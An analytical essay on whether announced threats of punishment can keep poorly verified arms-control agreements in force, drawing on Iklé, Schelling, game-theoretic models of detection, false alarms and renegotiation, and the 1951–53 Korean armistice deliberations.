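# Can a standing threat of punishment keep a poorly verified agreement in force?

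## What a threat declared after signing has to do

Governments that negotiate a ceasefire or a limit on weapons usually want to check that the other side keeps its word. The other side often refuses. Inspectors learn where the factories and bases are, and a government that expects to fight again has good reason to keep their locations from its enemy. The negotiators can then give up the agreement, or sign it with whatever inspection they can get and announce that they will punish any violation, if necessary by going back to war. The allies who had fought in Korea made such an announcement in 1953, and the United States threatened Iran in similar terms in 2026. Such a threat can substitute for inspectors only if the other side believes that it will be punished if it cheats and left alone if it complies.

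*Verification* means the inspections, records, intelligence and sensors, such as a camera inside a uranium plant, that one party uses to learn whether another is complying. A *standing threat* is an announced intention, with no end date, to punish any violation of an agreement, such as "If you ever rearm, we will bomb." An ultimatum that expires on Friday is not a standing threat. The *credibility* of a threat is how strongly the threatened party believes that the punishment would come. A threat to start a nuclear war over a late inspection report would have almost none. *Assurance* is the promise, stated or implied, that a party that complies will not be punished. For example, a landlord who threatens to evict tenants for unpaid rent implies that tenants who pay can stay.

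Violations differ in how easily others can see them. When an armoured division drives across a ceasefire line, everyone knows within hours, so this is a *self-revealing violation*. A secret stockpile of nerve gas is a *hidden violation*, because only inspection or intelligence can find it. A standing threat deters the invasion much more easily than the stockpile, and not only because the stockpile is harder to find.

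### Iklé's question

The American strategist Fred Iklé wrote the classic statement of this problem while the great powers were discussing a ban on nuclear tests and public debate was mostly about detection. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection does not deter anyone who expects to gain more from evasion than he would lose if it were discovered. Iklé (1961) continued the argument in *After Detection—What?*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. Even a nearly perfect inspection system could fail, because a violator might talk the injured parties out of responding, find a way around their response, or absorb it.

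*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) gives a full account of how Iklé assessed the possible responses. He expected little from world opinion, because public memory is short. He expected economic and political sanctions to worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and doubted that sanctions would hold up without military measures behind them. He also thought the injured government might prefer to ignore an evasion that had already happened rather than risk its other policies.

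Iklé distinguished military responses that restore the earlier balance from those that go further. Suppose a country secretly tests a new warhead under a test ban. If the other side's only response to detection is to resume its own tests, the cheating country gains a lead if it goes unnoticed and, if caught, returns to the arms race that would have continued without the treaty. Iklé summed up the cheat's position as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter such a government, the injured party has to leave it worse off than if it had never signed. This requires the injured party to make what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and risking a sharper military competition. He was pessimistic about governments' willingness to do this.

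A party that makes a standing threat is trying to answer Iklé's question in advance. It declares that it will punish violations and hopes that it will never have to. The threat does not improve detection, and weak detection also weakens the response. Iklé thought that democratic governments could not sustain a penalty unless the public saw the evidence of a violation as authoritative and impartial. In 2001, Roberts found this harder to achieve than Iklé had imagined. The Reagan administration failed to convince its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and the Clinton administration failed to convince critics that the pharmaceutical plant it bombed in Sudan had made weapons. Roberts adds that allies sometimes dispute the evidence because it is more convenient than joining in the punishment. But inspectors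 from a neutral body would have made that excuse harder to use.

Roberts also points to changes that Iklé did not foresee. By 2001 the United States had joined more than thirty arms-control measures, many of them with permanent bodies to hear complaints, and the UN Security Council had become a court of last resort for several treaties. An injured party can take its evidence to these bodies, but they do not guarantee that other states will support it. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states in Iraq's, because the cheating did not endanger them. A state that counts on a coalition to back its threat therefore has to consider which members the violation would hurt.

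### Who breaks agreements, and why

Iklé had in mind a government that cheats on purpose. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, doubted that most breaches are deliberate. They argued that nobody can measure how well states comply with agreements in general. They therefore treated the claims that states mostly keep their agreements and that states break them whenever doing so benefits them as competing assumptions, not findings, and preferred the first. They traced most breaches to vague treaty language, to governments that lack the means to do what they promised, and to social or economic changes that nobody expected at signing. If they are right, a government in breach mostly needs clearer rules, more openness and practical help, and punishing it achieves little.

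Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted most of the description, agreeing that states comply at high rates and that enforcement has had little to do with it, but rejected the conclusion. They argued that governments choose which treaties to write, and often choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. Almost every driver would obey a motorway speed limit of 250 kilometres an hour without any police patrols, but that would not show how drivers behave under a limit of 80. The more an agreement requires a state to give up, the greater its temptation to cheat and the more it matters whether anyone will punish it. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs later returned to this dispute with what was by then known as the managerial school, whose members regarded formal enforcement provisions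 as almost irrelevant.

For the agreements at issue here, Downs and his colleagues seem closer to the truth about motive. A state that hands over weapons it would want in the next war is giving up a great deal, and states don't threaten war over a treaty that requires no sacrifice. But Chayes and Chayes are right that some breaches result from confusion rather than fraud, which should worry the state making the threat. In biology, as Roberts observes, treaties permit defensive research and forbid offensive research, and the boundary between them is unclear. A defeated army may be unable to account for all its shells because a clerk burned the ledger. A threat to punish "any violation" covers these breaches as well as fraud, and the agreement lacks the inspectors who would be best placed to tell them apart.

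### The promise inside the threat

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the power to hurt works only if the victim knows which of his own actions will bring on the pain and which will prevent it. A man who says "one more step and I shoot" must also convey that he will not shoot if the other stops, because otherwise the other has no reason to stop.

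A government that expects punishment if it cheats and peace if it complies has a reason to comply. A government that expects punishment in both cases will ignore the threat when deciding whether to comply, and may well keep the forbidden weapons because it would rather face an attack with them than without them. A frightening threat with no believable assurance can therefore encourage the violation that the threatener wants to prevent. Monteiro writes in *Why U.S. Power Does Not Deter Challenges* that America's foes must believe that punishment follows "if and only if they defy us".

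Schelling thought that some assurances are much easier to give than others. When the demand is "do not advance", the threatener shows restraint by taking no action, and each day it does so is further evidence. When the demand is "move back a mile", the target cannot know beforehand whether a demand for a second mile will follow. Weakly verified agreements can contain either kind of demand. A ceasefire line mostly requires armies to stay where they are, while a disarmament clause requires one side to destroy its weapons before it learns whether the other side is satisfied.

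Whether an assurance is believable depends partly on who gives it. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that military power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so. A state that would win a war with few losses can come back with further demands, and its target knows this. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls a closely related trade-off the "assurance dilemma" and uses it to explain why strong states, by his count, get their way only about a third of the time. According to Cebul and colleagues, a strong state can make its assurances more believable by building a reputation for restraint, which it does by leaving alone the countries that gave in to it before.

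A survey experiment in March 2018 tested the argument on 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. The researchers varied whether China or the United States was the stronger military power in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam or had later pressed for more. Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.4 of a point on a five-point scale and lowered belief in the assurance by about 0.2. A record of restraint towards Vietnam raised belief in the assurance by roughly a third of a point, did not detectably lower belief in the threat, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

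The experiment supports the idea that assurances matter, but it does not show that greater power makes coercion less effective. In this scenario, Chinese superiority made respondents less willing to resist, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. The typical respondent had begun by thinking China about as likely as not to act, so the threat could still become more believable. Cebul and colleagues suggest that superiority could have the opposite effect for a state whose threats everyone already believes. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their respondents were also ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, and leaders may weigh a rival's future conduct more carefully.

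History gives the idea some further support. According to research that Cebul and colleagues cite on China's entry into the Korean War, Mao stopped believing American promises of restraint once American troops had crossed the 38th parallel in October 1950. In 2003 Muammar al-Gadhafi sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for his overthrow before he dismantled Libya's nuclear programme. Eight years later the United States intervened militarily against him, and any government that receives a similar promise now can consider that precedent. The overall record of coercion is harder to interpret. Cebul and colleagues cite a review of fifteen prominent American attempts that found no complete success, but attempts tend to become prominent when the target has resisted, so the review may have missed threats that worked quietly.

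In Kydd and McManus's model, from *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, however, assurances are necessary only where war would break out without them. Threats are useful in a wide range of disputes, because they win the threatening state a better deal among the many that both sides would prefer to war. A state that merely gives up a disputed island may not need much reassurance, but disarmament looks like a harder case, since a state that complies also becomes easier to attack.

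Weak verification damages the assurance in a way that Cebul and colleagues did not study. In their study, the target fears that the threatener will make further demands. A target that cannot prove its compliance must also fear that an honest threatener will punish it by mistake. Suppose a government has destroyed its stockpile but admits no inspectors, and its rival sees trucks leaving a depot at night and hears from a defector. If the rival punishes on evidence like this, it will sometimes punish innocent governments, and they will know that in advance. Waiting for proof would take a very long time, which a guilty government would also know. Better inspection eases both problems, while a more violent threat eases neither and makes a mistaken punishment more harmful.

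The two fears also reinforce each other. Where nobody can establish the facts, a greedy threatener can pass off an attack as punishment for a breach, so the target has trouble telling an error from a pretext. This is mostly not a problem when violations are self-revealing, as invasions are, because a government does not need inspectors to prove that it has not invaded its neighbour.

### When the threatener speaks

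A threatener can make its threat in the text of the agreement, alongside the text by prior arrangement, or on its own after both sides have signed. The choice affects both the assurance and what the threatener would lose by not carrying out the threat.

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) gives the standard account of that loss. It models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers politically at home, and this damage, which political scientists call audience costs, grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who had no intention of fighting would avoid adding to it, so a rival can learn something about a leader's intentions from a public threat.

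A standing threat fits this model awkwardly, because Fearon's costs accumulate during a confrontation and a threat issued at a signing ceremony may go unused for ten years. Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, reports that Tomz (2007) found larger audience costs when a country backs down after fighting has begun, but no evidence that leaders can raise them beforehand by displays of force. If so, a leader has few ways to make a standing threat more binding in peacetime. Cebul and colleagues cite other scholars who doubt that audience costs are much use as signals at all.

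A state that backs out of a commitment also leads other states to doubt its other commitments. Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment* that a state cannot undo a commitment by declaration, since a commitment so easy to undo would have been worthless to begin with. When the Berlin Wall went up, American officials explained that nobody had violated their essential rights, but they persuaded only some of their audience. The wording of a threat can limit this damage. In September 1962 the Soviet government announced that an attack on Cuba would be the beginning of the unleashing of war. When the US Navy closed in on the island the next month, Moscow accused Washington of piracy, which was not war, so Moscow did not have to carry out its threat.

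These burdens fall differently depending on when the threat is made. If the threat is written into the agreement, the threatened party accepts the punishment along with the obligation. A War on the Rocks article on how governments might verify limits on AI describes such an arrangement, in which the parties agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. Before signing, the threatened party can bargain over the size of breach that counts, the standard of evidence, who judges, how long it has to put things right, and how severe the penalty may be. A list of punishable acts also gives it written assurance, by implication, that other acts are safe. A threatener that fails to act lets down its co-signatories and shows everyone that the clause may not be enforced, though it has a respectable excuse if the evidence fell short of the agreed standard. Such a clause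 is hard to get, because a government that has just refused to admit inspectors will not readily sign an agreement that authorises others to bomb it.

A threatener can instead prepare a separate declaration, perhaps with allies, and show it to the other side before the signing. The other side then accepts the agreement knowing about the threat, but does not accept that the threat is legitimate. Because it has not yet signed, it can ask for narrower wording or a matching promise of restraint, and refuse to sign if it gets neither. The promise of restraint is worth having, since Cebul and colleagues cite evidence that leaders face audience costs if they drift into a conflict after publicly promising to stay out. Backing down may be harder for the threatener than it first appears, because allies have signed the declaration and legislators may have accepted weak inspection only because of it.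 All this assumes that the other side knew about the declaration before signing, since it could not bargain over one that the allies had settled in secret.

When one side issues the threat alone after signature, the other party has accepted the agreement but not the threat, and it has given up its best leverage by signing. It can protest, slow its own performance or threaten to leave, but to a suspicious rival the last two look like the start of a violation. The threatener alone decides what counts as a breach, how much evidence is enough and how hard to strike. To the other side, this can resemble Schelling's second mile, a new demand on a party that has only just agreed to the first, and it does not help the threatener's reputation for restraint.

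A threat declared after signing is probably also the easiest kind to abandon, because no ally has co-signed it and no clause lapses if the threatener does nothing. Abandoning it does some political harm, at home and abroad, to the leader who made it, but may do less to a successor who never repeated it. Cebul and colleagues note that reputations sometimes attach to the person and not to the state, especially where one leader dominates policy.

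Whenever the threat was made, the public can punish a leader for inaction only if it knows that a violation occurred. It will know about an invasion, but after a hidden violation, a leader who would rather not fight can call the intelligence inconclusive, and hardly anyone outside the government knows enough to disagree. The other side can work this out too, so it will take the threat least seriously for the violations that inspectors would have been looking for.

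## How large the threat must be when violations are hard to see

A government that fully believes a threat may still cheat if the punishment is too small to outweigh the gain. How large the punishment must be depends on two probabilities. The *detection probability*, p, is the chance that a violation produces evidence strong enough to trigger punishment. The *false alarm rate*, a, is the chance that the threatener mistakes a complying party for a violator and punishes it. Suppose customs officers fine every traveller their sniffer dog barks at. If the dog barks at four in five smugglers and one in twenty honest travellers, p is 0.8 and a is 0.05.

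### A single chance to cheat

Let G be what a government gains by violating an agreement, and D the damage that the punishment would do to it, in the same units. Assume for now that the threatener always punishes when the evidence is strong enough. A government that violates gains G and expects to lose pD. A government that complies gains nothing extra and still expects to lose aD, because the threatener sometimes punishes by mistake. Complying is the better choice if −aD is at least as large as G − pD, or

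(p − a)D ≥ G.

The table applies this condition to a government that would gain 10 by cheating.

| Detection probability (p) | False alarm rate (a) | Smallest punishment that deters (D) | Expected loss of an honest party (aD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.12 | 0.1 | 500 | 50 |

With good inspection, a punishment a third larger than the gain is enough, but when the evidence is poor, the punishment has to be ten or fifty times the gain. A self-revealing violation such as an invasion has *p* close to 1 and *a* close to 0, so a punishment slightly larger than the gain will deter it.

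The last column matters to a government that intends to comply. Suppose the agreement is worth 8 to it. With good inspection, it expects to lose less than 1 to mistaken punishment, so it should sign. In the second case, it expects to lose 10 that way and would do better with no agreement. A threat large enough to deter cheating can therefore lead every government that has a choice to refuse the deal.

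If p equals a, the left side of the condition is zero and no punishment is large enough. This would happen if the threatener relied on a hostile neighbour who made accusations regardless of the facts. A careful cheat may even keep tidier records than an honest government that has lost its own, so a could exceed p. A larger threat would then make cheating more attractive.

At the smallest punishment that deters, the honest party's expected loss is G/(p/a − 1), so for a given G it depends only on the ratio of p to a. A threatener can therefore reduce this loss by demanding stronger evidence before it acts, provided that doing so raises the ratio. Suppose a loose standard catches 70% of cheats and 20% of honest parties, while a strict one catches 40% of cheats and 2% of honest parties. With G at 10, the loose standard requires a punishment of 20, and an honest party loses 4 on average. The strict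 standard requires a punishment of about 26, and an honest party loses about 0.5 on average. The strict standard needs a somewhat harsher punishment because it misses more cheats, but it rarely punishes an honest party.

This reasoning works less well for very severe punishments. The condition treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 500 as equivalent to a certain loss of 50, and few rulers would see it that way if losing 500 meant the destruction of their government. A target also cannot lose more than it has. If a regime values its survival at 200, threatening it with a loss of 500 deters it no more than threatening it with a loss of 200, and it would cheat in the table's last case.

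### An agreement that runs for years

Most agreements last beyond a single decision, so a party that breaks an agreement usually risks losing its future benefits. Suppose an agreement is worth v to a party in every period, and a violation brings that party an extra g in the period it occurs. Parties discount each future period by a *discount factor*, d. If d is 0.9, a benefit of 100 next period is worth 90 now. They follow a *trigger strategy*, which means they cooperate until a bad signal appears and then punish for a set time. In the simplest version, a single bad signal ends the agreement for good.

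Let V be the value of the agreement to a party that always complies. The party receives v now, and with probability 1 − a the agreement survives into the next period, when it is again worth V. So V = v + d(1 − a)V, which gives V = v/(1 − d + da). A party that cheats once gains g, but the agreement then survives with probability 1 − p instead of 1 − a. It puts an extra d(p − a)V at risk, and it complies if g is no larger than this, or

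g/v ≤ d(p − a)/(1 − d + da).

With d = 0.9, a = 0.05 and p = 0.5, the limit is about 2.8, so the agreement holds even if a party could gain nearly three times a year's benefit by cheating. If p falls to 0.1, the limit falls to 0.31, and a party that could gain even a third of a year's benefit will cheat. Even if nobody cheats, false alarms at a = 0.05 end the agreement after 20 years on average, which reduces its value at the outset from 10v to 6.9v.

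Patience helps only up to a point. A patient party cares more about losing the agreement, but it also knows that a false alarm will probably end the agreement eventually. As d approaches 1, the limit approaches p/a − 1. With p at 0.1 and a at 0.05, even a party that cared about the distant future as much as the present would cheat for any gain larger than one period's benefit.

Ending an agreement permanently is often a harsher punishment than the parties need. In the case with p at 0.5, if cheating gains one period's benefit (g = v), suspending the agreement for four periods after each bad signal is enough to deter cheating. The agreement is then worth 8.7v instead of 6.9v because it resumes after every false alarm. If cheating gained 2.5v, the suspension would have to last 19 periods. A shorter punishment makes the agreement more valuable to parties that comply, but it cannot deter cheating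 that a permanent punishment would fail to deter.

Economists worked this out for cartels, in which firms secretly agree to restrict output and keep prices high. In Green and Porter's (1984) model in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, the firms cannot see how much their rivals produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces but also when demand is weak. They agree on a trigger price, and when the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel. A firm's value follows the same formula as V above, with the profits of ordinary competition added as a floor.

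In this equilibrium, price wars happen even though no firm cheats. Each firm knows that weak demand caused the low price, because it can work out that cheating would have been unprofitable for its rivals. The firms still fight the price war because cheating would become profitable if they let low prices pass. In Green and Porter's example, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling below the trigger, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms would fight about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in it. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel in the 1880s.

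Porter had also shown that the most profitable cartel of this kind restricts output a little less than a monopolist would, to have fewer and shorter price wars. Governments can similarly negotiate a less demanding treaty limit. The comparison is imperfect because Green and Porter assume that all the firms see the same price and cannot single out one suspect for punishment. A government that punishes on secret intelligence can single out its target, but the target cannot see that intelligence.

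Green and Porter's firms punish only by going back to ordinary competition. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, looked for the best symmetric arrangement when firms can choose other punishments. In that arrangement, firms produce one of only two quantities and divide all possible prices into two sets. After each period, they either restart the best arrangement available to them or begin the worst one, depending on which set the price falls in. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), Pearce explains why the punishment should be so severe. A cartel that punishes mildly has to punish over a wider range of prices, and a wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. The same reasoning favoured the strict standard of evidence above. Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory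 of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, extended the result well beyond cartels and showed that, under certain conditions, every efficient arrangement must switch between extremes in this way.

Governments should apply the result with some care. In these models, the firms are willing to go through with even the worst phase and can eventually leave it. Governments may not be able to recover from a war, and the case for rare, severe punishment is weaker if a single mistake can't be undone.

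### Announcing the inspections

The calculations so far treat p as fixed, but an inspector can raise it by choosing well when to look. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, was among the first to study this as a game, in which the inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover. Suppose the inspector has one visit over two days. A government gains 10 from a violation that he misses and loses 10 from one that he catches. If he always comes on the same day, the government will violate on the other.

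The inspector therefore has to be unpredictable. If he comes on the first day with probability one third, the government gains an average of 3.3 by cheating that day, because it gains 10 two times in three and loses 10 one time in three. Waiting also brings it an average of 3.3, because one time in three he will have used up his visit and it can cheat safely on the second day. The government has no reason to prefer either course, and in equilibrium it sometimes cheats on the first day. If the inspector expected it always to wait, he would save his visit for the second day, and it could cheat safely on the first.

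Michael Maschler, an Israeli mathematician, changed one assumption by letting the inspector commit to a schedule in advance. An inspector who has announced the one-in-three schedule and cannot go back on it can no longer choose to save his visit. If he raises the first-day probability very slightly above one third, the government does strictly better by waiting, so it complies on the first day. On the second day it cheats only if the visit has already been used. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, proved this for a much larger family of games. The committed inspector uses the same random schedule as the uncommitted one, but the other side complies for as long as inspections remain. The inspector gains from this because he prefers compliance to catching a cheat. He would gain nothing from the announcement if he cared only about winning, as in chess.

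Later work took false alarms into account. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) treat an inspection as a statistical test on data that a cheat may have falsified. One of their main applications is material accountancy, in which inspectors compare the amount of nuclear material in a plant with the amount expected from its records. Because of measurement errors, the two never match exactly, so the inspector has to decide how large a discrepancy counts as a violation. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) assume that the inspector announces his procedures beforehand, and find that under reasonable assumptions the other side then complies.

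Like the inspector, a threatener could announce what evidence it will act on and how it will respond. The gain depends on the threatener being unable to change its mind later, and an agency with written procedures can bind itself this way more easily than a president can. A random schedule is also hard to check, because nobody can tell from a handful of visits whether the inspector drew the dates at random or picked them.

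### The punisher's own calculation

So far we have assumed that the threatener punishes automatically. In practice it will punish only if it would lose less by doing so than the future compliance and reputation it protects are worth. Suppose the other side's compliance is worth 5 a year to the threatener, and that ignoring one violation would end that compliance for good. With d at 0.9, compliance from next year onwards is worth 45 today, so the threatener would accept a war in which it lost 40 but not one in which it lost 60. If ignoring the violation would end only a tenth of that future compliance, it would accept a loss of no more than 4.5.

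This limits how large a useful threat can be. More damaging punishments are usually harder to carry out, so beyond some point larger threats are less credible. If the other side thinks the threatener is 60% likely to carry out a punishment of 100, the threat counts for 60. If it thinks the threatener is only 10% likely to carry out a punishment of 500, the threat counts for 50. A threatener therefore can't credibly make most of the very large threats in the table, and will often find it easier to increase deterrence by improving inspection.

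Doubt about guilt lowers the ceiling further. If p is 0.2 and a is 0.1, and 100 of 1,000 governments cheat, then 20 of the cheats set off an alarm, and so do 90 of the 900 honest governments. Only 20 of the 110 alarms, or about 18%, are real. The share falls as deterrence improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 cheat, about 2% of the alarms are real. A threatener that judges each alarm on its merits will then almost always decline to punish, and once the other side realises this, the threat stops working. Green and Porter's firms face the extreme version of this problem, since they must punish when they know that nobody is guilty.

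Both sides may also prefer to call the punishment off. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets −1. The textbook way to sustain cooperation is to threaten that both will defect for ever after anyone cheats. But this hurts the innocent player as much as the guilty one. After a violation, either could suggest going back to 2 each, and both would be better off if they agreed. A player who expects the punishment to be called off in this way has little reason to fear it.

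Farrell and Maskin call an arrangement *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never requires the players to follow one of its continuations when another would be better for both. Permanent mutual defection fails this test, but a different punishment passes. After a violation, the cheat has to cooperate for a while as the victim defects, so that the cheat gets −1 and the victim gets 3 each round, and then both return to cooperation. The victim is willing to carry out the punishment because it gets 3 instead of 2. The cheat accepts it because refusing only starts the punishment again. In this game, one round of punishment is enough if d is at least one third, because the cheat gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 in the next round, when it gets −1 instead of 2.

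In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's general proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The prisoner's dilemma example does not depend on that proof, since the numbers above are enough to check it. Economists have also disagreed about how to define a renegotiation-proof arrangement, and *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls the question a longstanding challenge for the theory.

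Renewed war looks much more like mutual defection than like penance. Both sides lose by it, so both have a reason to settle for an apology and a promise to do better. Iklé's injured government is in the same position, because it would rather overlook an evasion than upset its other policies. A threatener would do better to choose punishments that hurt it little or even benefit it, such as keeping money it had frozen or demanding extra inspections that the cheat pays for. These punishments are milder than war, but the other side is more likely to believe they will be carried out.

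Some parties are hard to punish in this way because they get little out of the agreement. Farrell and Maskin applied their test to two firms competing on price and found that a fully profitable cartel survives only if each firm gets nearly a third of the profits. If one firm's share is too small, the other cannot make it worse off without giving up much of its own profit. A disarmament agreement that leaves one side with almost nothing to lose may have the same weakness. But the model assumes that both players see every violation, so it doesn't cover what they would agree to forgive when they dispute whether a violation happened.

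### States that act on suspicion

Two models apply these ideas to states that must decide whether to attack on uncertain evidence. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, such as a nuclear weapons programme, which a state can choose not to make. Political scientists have often focused instead on economic growth, and argued that a country will attack a fast-growing rival before it becomes too strong. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state decides whether to make a military investment, and its adversary decides whether to attack first.

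Monteiro explains in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that there is no war if an adversary can see perfectly whether a state is investing in a large and rapid shift in power. The state does not invest, because the adversary would attack if it did. This standing threat deters the state even if no one declares it. If the adversary might miss the investment, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

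A much simpler game with invented numbers shows the danger. Suppose the adversary would lose 100 if the state had a secret weapons programme, and 30 if it fought a preventive war that stopped the programme. The adversary has no evidence of whether the state is arming. If it were sure that the state was complying, it would never attack and the state could safely arm, but if it were sure that the state was arming, it would attack and arming would be pointless. In equilibrium the state arms 30% of the time, which leaves the adversary indifferent between war and peace, and the adversary sometimes attacks. Because it attacks without evidence, 70% of its attacks hit a state that has not armed. If the adversary would lose only 10 from the war, the state would arm just 10% of the time, and 90% of the attacks would be mistakes. When war would harm the adversary less, its threat is more credible and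 the state cheats less often, but a larger share of the attacks hit innocent states.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky wrote *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020) with cyberattacks in mind, where a victim may not know who attacked it or whether anyone did. Their model has one defender and one or more potential attackers. The defender receives a signal that may be a false alarm, miss a real attack, or point to the wrong attacker, and then decides whether to retaliate. An attacker attacks only if its gain exceeds the amount by which attacking raises its risk of retaliation, which is the one-period condition with D set to 1. The defender retaliates only if the benefit of hitting a guilty party exceeds the probability that the suspect is innocent, multiplied by the loss from a mistake. The model assumes that retaliation would always be worthwhile if guilt were certain, so it leaves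 out the losses from war that make many threats hard to believe.

The United States nearly made such a mistake in 1998, in a case known as Solar Sunrise. The Department of Defense discovered intruders in its computer networks while it was preparing for possible military action in support of weapons inspections in Iraq. The intrusions appeared to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. According to Baliga and colleagues, the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before discovering that the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

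In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, but other improvements in intelligence can weaken it. In one example, the defender receives a warning after 75% of attacks and in 25% of periods without an attack. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks a quarter of the time, and the defender retaliates after two thirds of the warnings. Analysts then learn to recognise a piece of computer code that only this attacker uses, and they find it in a quarter of all attacks. The defender now retaliates whenever it finds the code. But a warning without the code is now weaker evidence of an attack, so the defender retaliates after only a third of those warnings. As a result, the attacker attacks a third of the time, up from a quarter.

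In Baliga and colleagues' model, when one of several potential attackers becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more often too. They also find that giving the defender a milder form of retaliation can weaken deterrence, because a defender unsure who is guilty will be tempted to use it in place of a harsher one. Adding a more destructive weapon always helps in their model. But the model does not let the target hit back, so that result should not reassure anyone considering a threat of war.

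The defender does better if it can commit to a policy of retaliation in advance. In the example, before the analysts discover the code, a defender committed to retaliating after slightly more than two thirds of its warnings would face no attacks, because an attacker would no longer gain from attacking. The defender would still retaliate in about one period in six, always against an innocent party. Discovering the code helps a committed defender, which can then promise to retaliate whenever it finds the code and after just over a third of the other warnings. This policy still deters every attack and halves the number of mistaken retaliations.

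Baliga and colleagues prove that a defender that can commit retaliates more often after at least some signals than one that cannot, and that every attacker attacks less as a result. After especially ambiguous signals, however, it may do best to retaliate less often than an uncommitted defender would, because when there are fewer attacks, a larger share of those signals are false alarms.

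## Korea, 1953: a threat of wider war in place of inspection

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. The United States and fifteen other countries sent forces to defend the South under the American-led United Nations Command, and China entered the war on the Northern side later that year. Armistice talks opened in July 1951, with the front close to the 38th parallel, where the war had begun. Everyone would notice if an army crossed an armistice line, so the Americans worried more about what China and North Korea would do behind it during a truce, and above all about airfields. By that autumn large numbers of Soviet-built MiG-15 fighters had appeared over Korea, and the North was rebuilding its runways. Jets flying from them could endanger the UN troops and perhaps Japan.

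The UN negotiators asked for a freeze on forces and facilities, and for observers who could travel anywhere in Korea to check it. Privately, the Americans would have accepted less (Schnabel and Watson 1998, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*). General Matthew Ridgway, the UN commander, thought unlimited inspection was unnecessary and unobtainable. He wanted forty observer teams at twelve places in the North and eleven in the South, plus joint flights over the whole peninsula, though he was willing to give up the flights. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that ground observers could watch about a hundred North Korean airfields without help from the air. But they told Ridgway on 16 November that neither ground nor air observation was worth a breakdown in the talks.

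The same message mentioned an alternative, in which the countries fighting under the UN might jointly announce "punitive action" against China if it committed a major violation. Planners at the National Security Council, which advises the president, called this the "greater sanction" and argued that no system of inspection could remove the danger of a new attack. In early December, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Ridgway that his forces would not be secure against a breach even if the other side accepted all his inspection terms.

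### The meeting of 10 December 1951

The State Department's *Memorandum for the President* (1951) summarises a meeting on 10 December between President Truman and his military and diplomatic advisers. Truman thought his negotiators had been too conciliatory and wanted no concessions on military installations such as airfields. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that nobody could enforce restrictions on rebuilding, because the Americans could never rule out that the other side was building new roads and houses. He said the best way to prevent a violation was to announce that the United States would "go all out against China" if one occurred.

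Bradley's example slightly understated what inspection could detect. Roads and houses are hard to police because civilians need them too, but a runway long enough for jets is easy to photograph from the air. Deciding how to respond to a new runway was harder than detecting it. Bradley himself preferred a reasonably satisfactory armistice to all-out war with China, and a president who shared that preference would be very unlikely to start such a war over a runway.

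Most of the others supported him. Frank Pace, the Secretary of the Army, said that if they could agree on what to threaten, they could afford to yield on smaller questions. General Hoyt Vandenberg of the Air Force wanted to bring the troops home and rely on the threat. Truman asked him whether Americans would accept that if it meant surrendering Korea. Thomas Finletter, the Secretary of the Air Force, thought the United States should act only through the UN and avoid anything serious enough to bring in the Russians.

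Admiral William Fechteler, the Chief of Naval Operations, was the main sceptic. He doubted that a threatening statement would impress China much, and he argued that by the time a violation came, the United States might have trouble elsewhere and not want to do what it had promised. He therefore opposed any statement that read as a threat or bound the government indefinitely. General Lawton Collins of the Army partly agreed about China but thought a UN statement might make the Russians hesitate. Truman ended the discussion by telling Bradley, "We'll have to go ahead with it, General." Ten days later he approved a paper that made the joint warning official policy and provided for the United States to deliver it alone if its allies refused.

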